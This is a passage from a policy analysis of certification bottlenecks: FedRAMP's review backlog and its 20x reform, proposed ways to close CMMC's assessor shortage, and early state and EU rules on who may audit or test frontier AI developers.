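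The program counts its work by federal fiscal year, which starts in October.

| Fiscal year | Packages submitted for final review | Services authorized |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67 | – |
| 2024 | – | 49 |
| 2025 | 69 by July | 144 |
| 2026 | – | Perhaps 165 by early July |

The submission counts come from a July 2025 update by FedRAMP (2025), which also lists 67 as the previous full-year record. A spokesperson for the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the program, gave FedScoop the figure for 2024. The 2025 total comes from the year-end review by FedRAMP (2025) and includes 13 services from the first pilot of the 20x reform.

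The 2026 figure is a rough estimate. FedRAMP had authorized a little more than 350 services when fiscal 2025 began, so it would have had about 500 by the end of that year. The July 2026 total of 662 is about 165 higher, but the two totals may not count services in the same way. In the same month, the software vendor C1Secure (2026) said that only about 500 services were authorized, which would mean almost no growth. FedRAMP's total is more credible because it comes from contacting each service, but it's weak evidence of how many services the program authorized during the year.

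### Where an application can wait

An application on the traditional route, called Rev5 after the revision of the NIST controls it uses, goes through four stages. The problems in the table come mostly from GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), which surveyed six agencies and 13 cloud providers.

| Stage | Who does the work | Problem reported |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor | A federal agency | Providers struggle to find one |
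| Security assessment | A 3PAO | 3PAOs are inconsistent |
| Agency decision | The sponsor's security staff | Too little money and staff, and providers that aren't ready |
| Final review | FedRAMP's program office | Waits of over a year in late 2024 |

GAO also heard complaints about slow responses throughout the process. It didn't measure how long each stage took, so its survey doesn't show which was slowest. But the providers' complaint about 3PAOs was inconsistency, and more 3PAOs would not necessarily fix that.

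Estimates for the whole process vary. C1Secure says the old route took 12 to 15 months and cost providers $250,000 to $1 million, but it sells software for the new route, so it benefits if the old one looks bad. FedRAMP says that by late 2024 a new applicant could expect to spend two to three years, even after finding a sponsor. If final review took one to two years of that, it was probably the longest stage.

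Costs are even less certain. The agencies and providers that GAO surveyed gave estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they used different methods. The White House budget office, OMB, had not told them which costs to track. In early 2026 FedRAMP proposed requiring assessment costs to be reported, but FedRAMP (2026) announced in February that it would not go ahead. As with CMMC, nobody can test for a shortage of assessors by tracking 3PAO fees over time.

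### When final review was the slowest step

Until 2024, a provider that couldn't find an agency sponsor could apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of DoD, GSA and the Department of Homeland Security. The board chose which services to take on. The government closed this route before it had a replacement. In a September 2024 letter, the House Oversight Committee (2024) said the closure had created a bottleneck and stranded providers who had already invested in the process.

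At the start of fiscal 2025, nearly 90 services were waiting for FedRAMP's final review, and the program planned to complete only 50 authorizations that year. At that pace it would have needed about 22 months to clear the queue, even if no new packages had arrived. That estimate matches FedRAMP's statement that final authorization took more than a year and sometimes close to two.

Each service in the queue already had a 3PAO's recommendation and an agency's authorization, so more 3PAOs could only have made the queue longer.

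In December 2024, FedRAMP made the backlog its main priority and moved nearly all of its staff onto it. By late April 2025, the queue was down to 25 packages and the program had authorized 29 services in a month (FedRAMP, 2025), a rate that would clear the remaining queue in less than a month. In June, FedRAMP (2025) reported that packages were taking 30 days or less from submission to authorization. The program also recognized two new 3PAOs in April, but they could hardly have contributed to that month's authorizations, since the packages in the queue had already been assessed.

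FedRAMP's queue clearly shrank, but its numbers don't fully add up. If the year began with 90 packages waiting and another 69 arrived by July, the 114 traditional authorizations by then would have left about 45. Yet the queue had already fallen to 25 in April. FedRAMP may have sent some packages back, or the 90 may include some that arrived after the year began.

Once FedRAMP had cleared the old packages, final review was no longer the slowest step. In July 2025 FedRAMP received six packages and authorized ten services, so it was working faster than new packages were arriving. It could have kept up that pace only if agencies had sponsored more services.

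Providers were also getting stuck earlier in the process. By July, FedRAMP had received 45 readiness reports, in which a 3PAO gives a preliminary view of whether a service could pass. The previous record for a full year was 31. These providers had found a 3PAO, but many still needed a sponsor, so extra 3PAOs would not have helped them either. According to FedRAMP (2026), some had lost their sponsors because of government-wide staffing and budget changes. In August 2026 the program opened two temporary routes, one for services that had lost a sponsor and one for services with a readiness designation.

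If the estimate of 165 authorizations by July 2026 is right, packages must have started arriving much faster after mid-2025. In that case, sponsorship constrained providers only temporarily, or constrained only some of them.

### Why the number of reviewers didn't grow with demand

When more providers want an assessment, 3PAOs earn more and can hire more assessors. FedRAMP's reviewers depend on a federal budget, which doesn't grow just because more packages arrive, and providers can't pay for more government reviewers themselves.

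FedRAMP's budget fell in fiscal 2025, after extra money from the 2021 pandemic relief law had run out. According to an unofficial copy of the program's public roadmap, its funding fell from about $24 million in fiscal 2024 to $11 million in 2025, and its staff fell from 80 people in January 2025 to 20 in July. FedRAMP ended the year with 28 staff and nearly ten vacancies it couldn't fill during a federal hiring freeze, according to the same copy. It called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk.

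The program's small size made the backlog easier to clear. A manager can move a few dozen people onto a queue of 90 cases and finish in months. DoD could not do the same for CMMC, where steady demand would be about 25,500 assessments a year.

### Faster work or lighter review

FedRAMP cleared the backlog partly by assigning more people to it and partly by making the review less demanding. The FedRAMP Board, which had replaced the Joint Authorization Board, let reviewers focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk. FedRAMP says it had previously been trying to eliminate all risk.

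Suppose a provider takes 60 days to fix a certain kind of software flaw. Under the old approach, a reviewer might have held up the package until the provider promised to fix them faster. Under the new one, the reviewer would check that the package states the 60 days clearly, and each agency would decide whether it could accept that.

FedRAMP doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. If the staffing figures are right, the lighter review probably mattered a great deal. In July 2025, with about 20 people, the program authorized ten services, compared with an average of four a month in fiscal 2024. But some of the earlier staff had been doing other work, including on a government-wide compliance platform that had cost millions of dollars. Moving people off such projects would have sped up reviews without making them less thorough.

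The 20x reform did little to shrink the queue. FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025, when the queue was already shrinking, and the first four pilot authorizations came in July. The pilot accounted for only 13 of the year's 144 authorizations.

The critics quoted in FedRAMP's year-end review complained about delays, not a loss of scrutiny. Three of the five were industry groups, whose members benefit from a quicker route to federal customers. But it is reasonable to worry about scrutiny, because the final review was a second check on 3PAOs, which providers had told GAO were inconsistent. Agencies had also told GAO that some providers applied with incomplete documents. A lighter final review is more likely to miss such weaknesses.

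FedRAMP responds that its approval has never allowed every agency to use a service automatically. Each agency must still read the security materials and decide whether to accept the risk. That only works if agencies have the staff to read them, and several told GAO that they lacked the resources to sponsor a service. Reading existing materials takes less work than sponsoring a service, but it often falls to the same overstretched security teams.

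To measure how much scrutiny FedRAMP gave up, a researcher would need to know how often the old final review found serious problems that both the 3PAO and the agency had missed. FedRAMP removed a year of waiting with little loss of security if such findings were rare, but if they were common, some services authorized in 2025 may have weaknesses that the old process would have caught.

### How 20x changes the work

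A Rev5 assessment covers one point in time, and FedRAMP says a Rev5 certification is based mainly on a review of filed paperwork. Under 20x, the provider must show that it achieves a set of security outcomes called Key Security Indicators (C1Secure counts 46) and keep the evidence up to date.

For example, a Rev5 provider might write a paragraph about how it limits administrator access. A 20x provider might instead run an automated check of its administrator accounts every day and publish the results in a format that software can read. A reviewer could then see whether the limits are working now, without reading a long description of how they are supposed to work.

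The reform also no longer requires providers to have an agency sponsor. Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, told a conference that sponsorship had been a barrier for many providers, FedTech reports. She hopes start-ups will now seek government customers earlier.

3PAOs still have a role, and 11 of them took part in the first pilot, but their work is likely to change. An automated check can pass every day and still miss half of a provider's servers, so an assessor has to judge whether it covers the right systems and tests the right thing. That requires an understanding of cloud engineering, whereas Rev5 relied more on skill in reviewing documents. A 3PAO with plenty of Rev5 staff could therefore be short of people for 20x.

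Some providers at the lowest level may not need a new FedRAMP assessment. The reform replaces the old impact levels with four classes. Class A is for entry-level use, and B, C and D roughly correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels. For Class A, FedRAMP (2026) accepts a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent auditor's report that many software companies already buy for their commercial customers. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, it has 12 months to start moving to a higher class, so this option may only delay demand for 3PAOs. It is also unclear how many providers will use it, because no participants in the first pilot wanted to reuse existing assessments such as SOC 2, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

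FedRAMP is also reducing the work that existing services create. Under the old rules, a provider needed approval before making a significant change to its service, and a few busy agency security teams held up these requests across the government. The software trade group BSA said in 2023 that approval took 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP is replacing these requests with notifications to agencies. This gives reviewers more time for new services, but an agency may learn about a risky change too late to stop it.

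### Pilot results and status in late 2026

The first pilot, for services at the Low level, had received 27 submissions and produced 13 authorizations by the end of September 2025. The second pilot, for Moderate services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions, according to Knox Systems' *FedRAMP News 2026*. FedRAMP granted the second pilot's first authorizations on March 6, and six more providers had received theirs by April 27.

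These results show that providers can get through the new process, but give little indication of how many cases FedRAMP could handle at full scale. FedRAMP limited who could join the second pilot. The first three participants had all succeeded in the earlier pilot, and each received five to six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting a package. Giving 500 providers the same attention would take 2,500 to 3,000 hours of the leaders' time.

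The pilot also required less assurance than the final rules, published in June 2026, and 26 companies received limited pilot certifications, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. Those companies must show progress toward the full rules or lose their certification.

Applications for Class A opened on August 3, 2026, and those for Classes B and C on August 31. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reports that by early November, FedRAMP had granted seven Class A certifications and one full Class C certification, to the AI company Perplexity. FedRAMP had not yet granted any full Class B certifications. Perplexity already had a pilot certification, so its case doesn't show how long a newcomer would take.

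Nearly 100 products had begun the process by then. That is close to the size of the old backlog, but many of these providers may still be preparing their evidence rather than waiting for review. If all of them were ready and FedRAMP continued at eight certifications every three months, the last would wait about three years. The pace will probably improve as reviewers and providers get used to the rules. A better test will be whether FedRAMP can meet its goal of certifying qualified services within 30 days of submission once it receives dozens of submissions each month.

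### Where the next queue could form

Removing the sponsor eliminates one delay but also much of the government's reviewing capacity. In its March 2026 notice, FedRAMP said it relied on spreading reviews across agencies because it had never had the money or staff to do them all. It said it could not take over the full traditional review for everyone without several years of extra funding. It designed 20x to make each review small enough for its own staff to handle at a basic level of demand.

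FedRAMP will stop accepting sponsored applications on June 11, 2027, and plans eventually to be the only body that grants initial certifications. In the two-stage example, this is like sending all the cases to a smaller group of reviewers and hoping that each review becomes short enough to compensate. If a sponsoring agency and FedRAMP together used to spend 100 hours reviewing a package, and FedRAMP alone now spends 20, the same number of FedRAMP staff could handle more packages only if they used to spend more than 20 hours on each.

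Agencies could also become the slowest step, since each still has to decide for itself whether to use a certified service. In May 2026, most had not yet reviewed a 20x package, and many weren't sure what to do with one, according to FedTech. FedRAMP wants agencies to decide in days or weeks. If they take months, faster certification won't bring providers federal customers much sooner.

Existing services will add to the review queue. Their Rev5 certifications remain active until at least the end of 2028, and FedRAMP tells providers to start planning their move to 20x now. Excluding the 26 pilot certifications, roughly 640 services would have to move. If each needs a review and they spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, FedRAMP would have about 27 cases a month before counting new applicants, compared with an average of 12 a month in fiscal 2025, its record year at the time.

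## Raising capacity or cutting demand, and what each measure gives up

FedRAMP cleared its review queue partly by making each review less demanding. CMMC has a much larger gap to close. If half of the assessors it had in June 2026 were active, they could complete about 4,850 assessments a year, but the full scheme would need about 25,500. DoD could get more assessments from existing assessors, require fewer assessments, or check only a sample of firms. Many of these proposals came in response to DoD's request for comments in summer 2026. Most would give it weaker evidence that contractors protect CUI.

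### One assessor and a reviewer

The Cyber AB (2026) asked DoD to lower the minimum number of certified assessors on each assessment from three to two. The Cyber AB counts the reviewer, who checks the results but isn't on the team. Under the proposal, a lead assessor could assess a small, well-organized contractor alone, and a reviewer would still check the work.

Dropping the second assessor would allow up to 50 percent more teams if all three people spent the same time on each assessment. 300 assessors could then form 150 teams instead of 100. Reviewers probably spend less time than the other team members, so the gain could be larger. Under Summit 7's assumptions, each of the two team members spends half a month on an assessment and the reviewer spends a quarter of a month, for a total of 1.25 months. Without the second assessor, the total falls to 0.75 months and capacity rises by two-thirds.

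However, the lead assessor would have to take over the second assessor's work. Capacity would rise by only 25 percent if that made the lead's part take 50 percent longer, and wouldn't rise at all if it took twice as long. The gain therefore depends on how many clients are too small to keep two assessors busy.

PreVeil proposes sending one assessor instead of three to small firms, which it says would cut the cost of an assessment by about two-thirds. That estimate holds only if the three now bill for equal time and the remaining one doesn't need longer. Taken literally, cutting the team to one would also remove the reviewer.

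A single assessor has no teammate to question a doubtful judgment. A reviewer can spot a missing record, but is less likely to notice that the assessor misunderstood an interview. One member of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement already complains that assessors reach different conclusions about the same environment, so firms with the same certificate may not have equivalent protection.

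### A commercial background check

The Cyber AB would also replace the government's Tier 3 investigation, which delays new assessors by several months, with a commercial background check. It points out that contractors' employees routinely handle CUI without a Tier 3 investigation, while assessors probably won't see CUI in most assessments. FedRAMP doesn't require the investigation for people who assess services at the Low and Moderate levels.

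If the change let each new assessor start four months sooner, then at 63 new assessors a month the workforce would be about 250 people larger, enough for another 1,200 assessments a year. After that one-time gain, it would grow at the same rate as before, unless the simpler check attracted more candidates.

Even if assessors never see CUI, they see descriptions of each client's defenses and the gaps in them. An assessor who visits two firms a month would learn the weaknesses of 24 defense contractors in a year, which could interest a foreign intelligence service. The Cyber AB says many commercial checks are as rigorous as Tier 3 but gives no comparison. DoD could let candidates start work after a commercial check while the government investigation continues, which would save the same time with less risk.

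### AI tools for sorting evidence

The Cyber AB suggests using AI to make assessments more efficient. It says the 2026 edition of the inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020 bars an AI tool from being the sole authority that issues a certificate, decides whether a firm conforms or reaches the final technical conclusions. A tool could still match a firm's documents to the 320 assessment objectives and flag any objectives with no evidence.

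If assessors spent 40 percent of their time reading documents and a tool halved that time, each assessment would take 20 percent less time and capacity would rise by 25 percent. The tool wouldn't shorten the interviews or the tests of safeguards.

The main risk is that an assessor accepts the tool's findings without checking them closely. DoD could measure how often the tool is wrong by having assessors repeat some of its work by hand. PreVeil is developing such a tool and hopes to run a pilot in 2027, but says the tool has not yet been validated. PreVeil also sells software that helps firms write the documents the tool would check, so a firm could produce documents that pass the tool's checks but don't match the firm's network.

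A contractor could also use such a tool to check itself before an assessor arrives. If the tool cut the share of firms that fail the readiness review from 30 to 15 percent, 85 of every 100 scheduled assessments would go ahead instead of 70. That would be 21 percent more assessments if C3PAOs couldn't refill the slots left empty by firms that fail. Assurance wouldn't fall, because a C3PAO would still do the full assessment.

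### Faster authorization of C3PAOs

Experts who told Host that CMMC needs thousands of C3PAOs would presumably want DoD to authorize them faster. If all 28 organizations that were seeking authorization in December 2025 had started work at once, each with seven assessors not already doing assessments elsewhere, they could have completed about 1,900 assessments a year. If they had hired those assessors from other C3PAOs, total capacity would not have changed.

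A 2025 audit by DoD's Inspector General found problems with C3PAO authorization even at the existing pace. *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the auditors checked 11 C3PAOs against the 12 requirements for authorization and found good documentation for ten. However, two C3PAOs had received authorization without signing a required agreement and code of conduct, and four had received it without anyone confirming that their quality control leads held the necessary certification. Between four and six of the 11 therefore had at least one gap, depending on how far these groups overlap.

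The auditors attributed the gaps partly to having no formal process for checking every requirement. They made ten recommendations, including that DoD set up such a process, change its contract with the Cyber AB to require the missing checks, and verify later that C3PAOs still qualify. DoD agreed with parts of the audit and accepted several recommendations in principle, but others remained open.

The audit examined how DoD and the Cyber AB vetted C3PAOs, not how well the C3PAOs assessed their clients, so it doesn't show that any contractor received a certificate it didn't deserve. A quality lead may also have had the certification even if nobody confirmed it. But the finding matters for the proposal to use smaller teams, because the reviewer would then be the only check on a lead assessor working alone.

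Collecting a signature and looking up a credential take little time, so DoD could fix these gaps without slowing authorization much. Most of the known delay is the wait for DIBCAC's assessment. Hiring more staff at DIBCAC would shorten the wait without lowering the standard. Skipping the assessment would be quicker, but C3PAOs with untested security would then hold sensitive evidence about their clients.

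### Clearer marking of CUI

More accurate marking of CUI would reduce the number of firms that need a certificate. At the November 2026 House hearing, Allison Giddens of Win-Tech urged defense agencies to mark CUI accurately at the source. According to MeriTalk, she also wanted subcontractors to be able to ask the government about a marking and get an answer by a set deadline.

One company in the Coalition's response said it had received documents marked as CUI that seemed to contain only public information about companies. It also said that government contracting systems generally list one business contact for each contractor. An agency can therefore send CUI to a contractor's ordinary mailbox even if the contractor has a separate, secure one.

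If clearer marking meant that 10 percent of firms no longer needed an assessment, assessors would have about 2,550 fewer to do each year, but nobody has published an estimate of the real share.

Removing a wrong marking gives up no protection. But officials under pressure to mark less would sometimes leave sensitive drawings unmarked, and those drawings could go to unassessed firms. DoD could check for missing markings by having specialists review a sample of unmarked documents.

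### Shared secure environments

The Cyber AB suggests letting small suppliers work on a secure system that belongs to the government or a prime contractor. Two witnesses at the November hearing made a similar proposal. A supplier could log in to view a drawing and prepare a bid without storing the drawing on its own computers.

DoD expects about 68,000 small firms to need certification by a C3PAO. If a fifth of them moved to shared environments and no longer needed their own certificates, assessors would do about 4,550 fewer assessments each year. With 50 suppliers in each environment, about 270 environments would need assessments, or about 90 a year. The net reduction would be about 4,460 assessments a year, and more if prime contractors already had certificates for these systems.

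This would work better for a company that designs parts on a computer than for one that makes them. Giddens said the approach could limit how much information companies keep after bidding, but that machine shops would still need printed drawings. A shop with CUI on paper must still protect it, so DoD would have to decide whether a much smaller assessment would be enough.

A specialist team can probably protect a shared system better than a five-person company can protect its own. But an attacker who broke into the shared system could reach the files of all 50 suppliers. The system's owner would also have to control what suppliers can download, because a drawing saved to an ordinary laptop is outside the protected system.

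### Credit for certificates already held

The Cyber AB wants CMMC to recognize accredited security certificates that a contractor already holds. Schellman's *RFI Response* (2026) proposes that if a firm has passed an assessment under FedRAMP, SOC 2 or ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security), assessors should check only what that assessment didn't cover. Schellman assesses companies under more than 90 frameworks, so it would benefit if a certificate under one counted toward another.

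The savings could be large where many firms use the same service. Suppose a cloud provider is responsible for 100 of the 320 objectives for each of 200 clients. If assessors check every objective at every firm, they make 64,000 checks. If they could check the provider's 100 once and the other 220 at each firm, they would make 44,100, or 31 percent fewer. In practice, they would save somewhat less, because they would also have to confirm that each client had set up the service correctly.

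PreVeil supports this approach for widely used platforms such as its own. Summit 7's *the dod said this was out of scope* (2026) makes a similar case for managed service providers, the outside companies that run many small firms' IT. PreVeil and Summit 7 could both benefit from this change.

How much assurance is lost depends on what the earlier assessment covered. A company might hold an ISO 27001 certificate for its head office but keep its CUI at a factory that the certificate doesn't cover. The Cyber AB acknowledges that not all controls will match, and recommends publishing tables that show which ones do. The tables would help firms that already hold other certificates, but not a machine shop that has none.

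### Partial reassessment after a change

According to the Cyber AB, a certified firm that makes a significant change to its network must pay for another complete assessment, even if its certificate hasn't expired. The Cyber AB proposes "delta" assessments that would cover only the change.

If 10 percent of the 76,598 firms made such a change each year, that would add about 7,700 full assessments, although some would replace renewals already due soon. If a partial assessment took a quarter of the time, the added work would fall to the equivalent of about 1,900 full assessments. Partial assessments wouldn't reduce the basic demand of 25,500 a year, which excludes reassessments after a change.

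An assessor who looks only at a new server might miss a problem it causes elsewhere on the network. But the current rule may also weaken security by giving firms a reason to put off improvements. A firm that would have to pay $40,000 for a new assessment might wait until its certificate expires to replace an old firewall. Partial assessments could therefore improve security overall, provided the assessor could widen the scope when necessary.

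The Cyber AB would also reduce the assessment burden for firms that monitor their safeguards continuously. DoD would then have more recent evidence about them, though someone would still have to check that the monitoring covered the right systems.

### Certificates that last five years

A simpler change, which isn't among the Cyber AB's proposals, would be to make certificates valid for five years instead of three. With 76,598 firms, this would cut steady demand by 40 percent, from about 25,500 assessments a year to about 15,300, and reduce the workforce needed from about 5,300 to 3,200.

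This would help little initially, because every firm would still need a first certificate. In year 4 of DoD's forecast, it would eliminate only about 500 renewals out of 17,100 assessments. The main benefit would come in year 7, when demand would fall from about 32,100 assessments to about 17,600.

DoD would then rely on older evidence. If firms renewed evenly over time, the average certificate would be two and a half years old instead of one and a half. A firm that let its security slip soon after an assessment could go almost five years before an outside assessor noticed. The firm would still have to affirm each year that it complies, but that is another form of self-reporting.

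### Spot checks instead of universal assessment

DoD could also let firms assess themselves and check only some of them, much as it is doing during the suspension, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Program Requirements*.

PreVeil proposes a stricter version for small firms, while larger ones would still need a C3PAO. Each small firm would upload its evidence every year, and a named executive would sign a statement of specific facts, for example that every account with access to CUI uses multifactor authentication. An AI tool would then either accept the evidence or refer the firm for a full assessment, which the firm would pay for. DIBCAC and C3PAOs would check a sample of firms, including some that the tool had accepted.

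If DoD picks a share *p* of firms at random to check each year, a firm's chance of being checked at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5 percent a year, a firm has a 14 percent chance of being checked at least once in three years (1 − 0.95³).

| Share checked each year | Checks a year, for 76,598 firms | Chance of a check within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,530 | 6% | 18% |
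| 5% | 3,830 | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 7,660 | 27% | 65% |
| 20% | 15,320 | 49% | 89% |

The June 2026 workforce could check about 6 percent of firms a year if half of the assessors were active. DIBCAC could not do this alone, because checking 5 percent would take more than ten times as many assessments each year as it had completed in total by October 2024.

With so few checks, the penalties would have to be large. Suppose a firm can save $100,000 over three years by skipping security work and lying about it. If it has a 14 percent chance of facing a check and the check always exposes the lie, the penalty must be at least about $700,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. If checks expose only half of lies, it must be at least about $1.4 million. Logzone's settlement of roughly $500,000 would be too small in either case, while the $13 million ILC settlement that Legal 500 describes would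 be more than enough. A small machine shop couldn't pay either settlement, but it might fear losing its contracts. Whistleblowers would also raise the risk of getting caught.

The AI tool could create new demand for assessors if it referred too many firms. Sending 10 percent of the 68,000 small firms to a C3PAO each year would alone require about 6,800 assessments, more than the June workforce could complete. PreVeil admits that the tool would flag some compliant firms and miss some noncompliant ones, and warns that a central store of contractors' security evidence would be an attractive target for spies.

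The Cyber AB says DoD can choose only among self-assessment, government inspection and third-party certification. In its view, self-assessment has already failed, even with the threat of penalties for false claims, and DoD can't build a large enough inspection force.

The Cyber AB has a large stake in this answer, because it would lose much of its role and fees if contractors no longer needed C3PAOs. But PreVeil, which wants self-assessment for small firms, agrees that self-assessment doesn't work without evidence and audits. PreVeil says DIBCAC's reviews routinely find security far below what firms report.

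This supports the claim that the old system failed, but firms under that system had little reason to expect a check. It doesn't show that self-assessment would fail if DoD checked 5 or 10 percent of firms every year and punished those that lied. The Cyber AB's point about government inspection doesn't rule out sampling either, since C3PAOs could carry out most of the checks.

Honest error is a harder problem for spot checks. The Cyber AB, whose own self-assessments fell short, points out that IT staff who report a gap may seem to be admitting poor performance. Penalties for lying also don't correct mistakes that nobody at the firm has noticed. With 5 percent sampling, six out of seven firms would go three years without an outside check for such mistakes.

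A small random sample would be useful even if DoD keeps universal certification. By checking 400 firms, DoD could estimate the noncompliance rate to within about five percentage points and then judge whether the rest of the industry needs more scrutiny.

### Comparing the measures

The table ranks the measures by how many assessors the full scheme would need, compared with 5,300 if nothing changed. The figures use the examples above, and the credit row assumes that half of firms would save 31 percent of the work. Only the figures for five-year certificates and spot checks follow directly from the number of firms. The others depend on untested assumptions, and the ratings for lost assurance are judgments.

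| Measure | Assessors needed | Assurance lost | New rulemaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks of 5% of firms a year | 800 | High | Probably, if permanent |
| Five-year certificates | 3,200 | Moderate | Yes |
| One assessor and a reviewer | 3,200 to 4,300 | Moderate | Yes |
| AI tools for sorting evidence | 4,300 | Low, if assessors check the results | Not for basic sorting |
| Shared environments for a fifth of small firms | 4,400 | Low to moderate | Probably not |
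| Credit for certificates already held | 4,500 | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Clearer marking that removes 10% of firms | 4,800 | Low | Probably not |
| Partial reassessment | 5,300, but avoids needing up to 1,200 more | Low | Yes |
| Commercial background check | 5,300, but about 250 start sooner | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Faster authorization through more DIBCAC staff | 5,300, but some start sooner | Very low | No |

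Spot checks are the only measure that would bring the full scheme within the capacity of the June workforce, but they give up the most assurance. Smaller measures could be combined. Clearer marking, shared environments and AI sorting would together reduce the number of assessors needed to about 3,100, and adding five-year certificates would reduce it to about 1,900. If the workforce grew by 63 people a month from its June level, it would reach 3,100 in just under three years and 1,900 in 14 months.

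The Cyber AB describes its proposals for cheaper assessments as "dials" that DoD could adjust now. But the minimum team, the background investigation and the three-year certificate are part of the CMMC program regulation, so changing them would probably take a new rule. The Cyber AB also says partial assessments would require changes to the regulation. Summit 7 argues that DoD can't finish new rules before the 2028 election. If that's right, DoD would have to rely until then mainly on clearer marking, shared environments, basic AI tools and more staff at DIBCAC.

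## Who could carry out mandatory frontier AI testing

CMMC would have required tens of thousands of firms to hire an outside assessor. Outside checks on frontier AI, the most capable AI models, would probably cover a dozen or so companies at most. But a leading AI developer is much harder to assess than a machine shop, and few people outside the developers have the skills to do it. No body like the Cyber AB exists to certify these assessors and publish monthly counts of them.

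### Auditing a company or testing its models

Outside checks on AI developers are either procedural audits or model tests. A procedural audit checks whether a company followed its own safety rules. A model test examines what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon, or how it behaves, such as whether it lies to users. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls all of these "evaluations", but they need different people to carry them out.

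Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous knowledge of biology, and to add safeguards before release if the model scores above a threshold. A procedural auditor would read the test report, find out who approved the release and interview the staff responsible for the safeguards. Much of this resembles a CMMC assessment, and an experienced auditor from another field could probably learn to do it.

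A model evaluator would give the model biology problems and judge its answers. The work requires a biologist who knows which steps in making a biological weapon are hard, and an engineer who can get the model to perform at its best. Testing the model's hacking skills would require a different expert.

A developer can pass a procedural audit even if its models are dangerous. For example, if its biology test is too easy to pass, the auditor may correctly find that the developer ran the test and acted on the result. Only someone who understands the test would notice that it missed the danger.

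### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026.

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as two of them. Each covered company must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

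The law requires an audit that is mostly procedural, although the Examiner says the law enables inspections of AI systems. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor does not have to test a model, but must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.

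The law may still create work for model evaluators indirectly. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The amount of work would depend on what each company promises. If a company promises outside tests of every major model, it would have to arrange them, and the auditor would check that it did.

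An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in a few specialists. That would increase the number of firms able to do the audits but not the number of specialists, and it could take some specialists away from testing models.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, argues that the auditors Illinois needs don't exist yet. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the group says there is no standard method, no credentialed group of auditors and no agreement on what evidence auditors should accept. Its members have an interest in avoiding new rules, but a company can't look up a qualified auditor as easily as a defense contractor can look up a C3PAO. Illinois left about 18 months between the signing of its law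 and the first audits.

### California's rules for auditors

California has two new laws about who may do this kind of work. One is SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for independent verification organizations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire one, and the office of its sponsor, Sen. McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework.

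The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the law's text, which defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A test of what a model can do would probably not count unless it were part of such an audit.

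Registering as an auditor is much easier than becoming a CMMC assessor. An auditor submits contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and a standard operating procedure. Registration requires no exam or minimum experience, but the people assigned to an audit must together have the skills it needs. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards automatically satisfy several of the requirements.

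The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature. Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber's representative told a committee there were no objective standards for judging the quality of an AI auditor, so a registry would create distrust. The final law partly reflects this objection, because it requires auditors to follow recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available."

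California is therefore organizing a supply of auditors before it requires anyone to hire them, while Illinois has set a date for audits without a system for approving auditors. California's approach is less likely to cause a backlog, but CMMC's history suggests people are slow to invest in a qualification when they can't be sure of customers.

More mandates may follow. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit." DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license verification organizations and require large frontier developers to hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

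### Model tests in Europe and voluntary promises in the US

The EU comes closer to asking for outside tests of the models themselves. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions, such as when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

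That exception works like a CMMC waiver. It prevents a shortage of evaluators from delaying a model, but the model then goes without the outside test. It also gives developers little reason to help new evaluators get started.

In the US, the main commitments are voluntary. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a process for the federal government to spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced models for national security risks (Newsday, 2026). With a one-month limit, evaluators can't put models in a queue. If three developers submit models in the same week, the government needs enough people to test all three at once, even if those people have little to do the following month.

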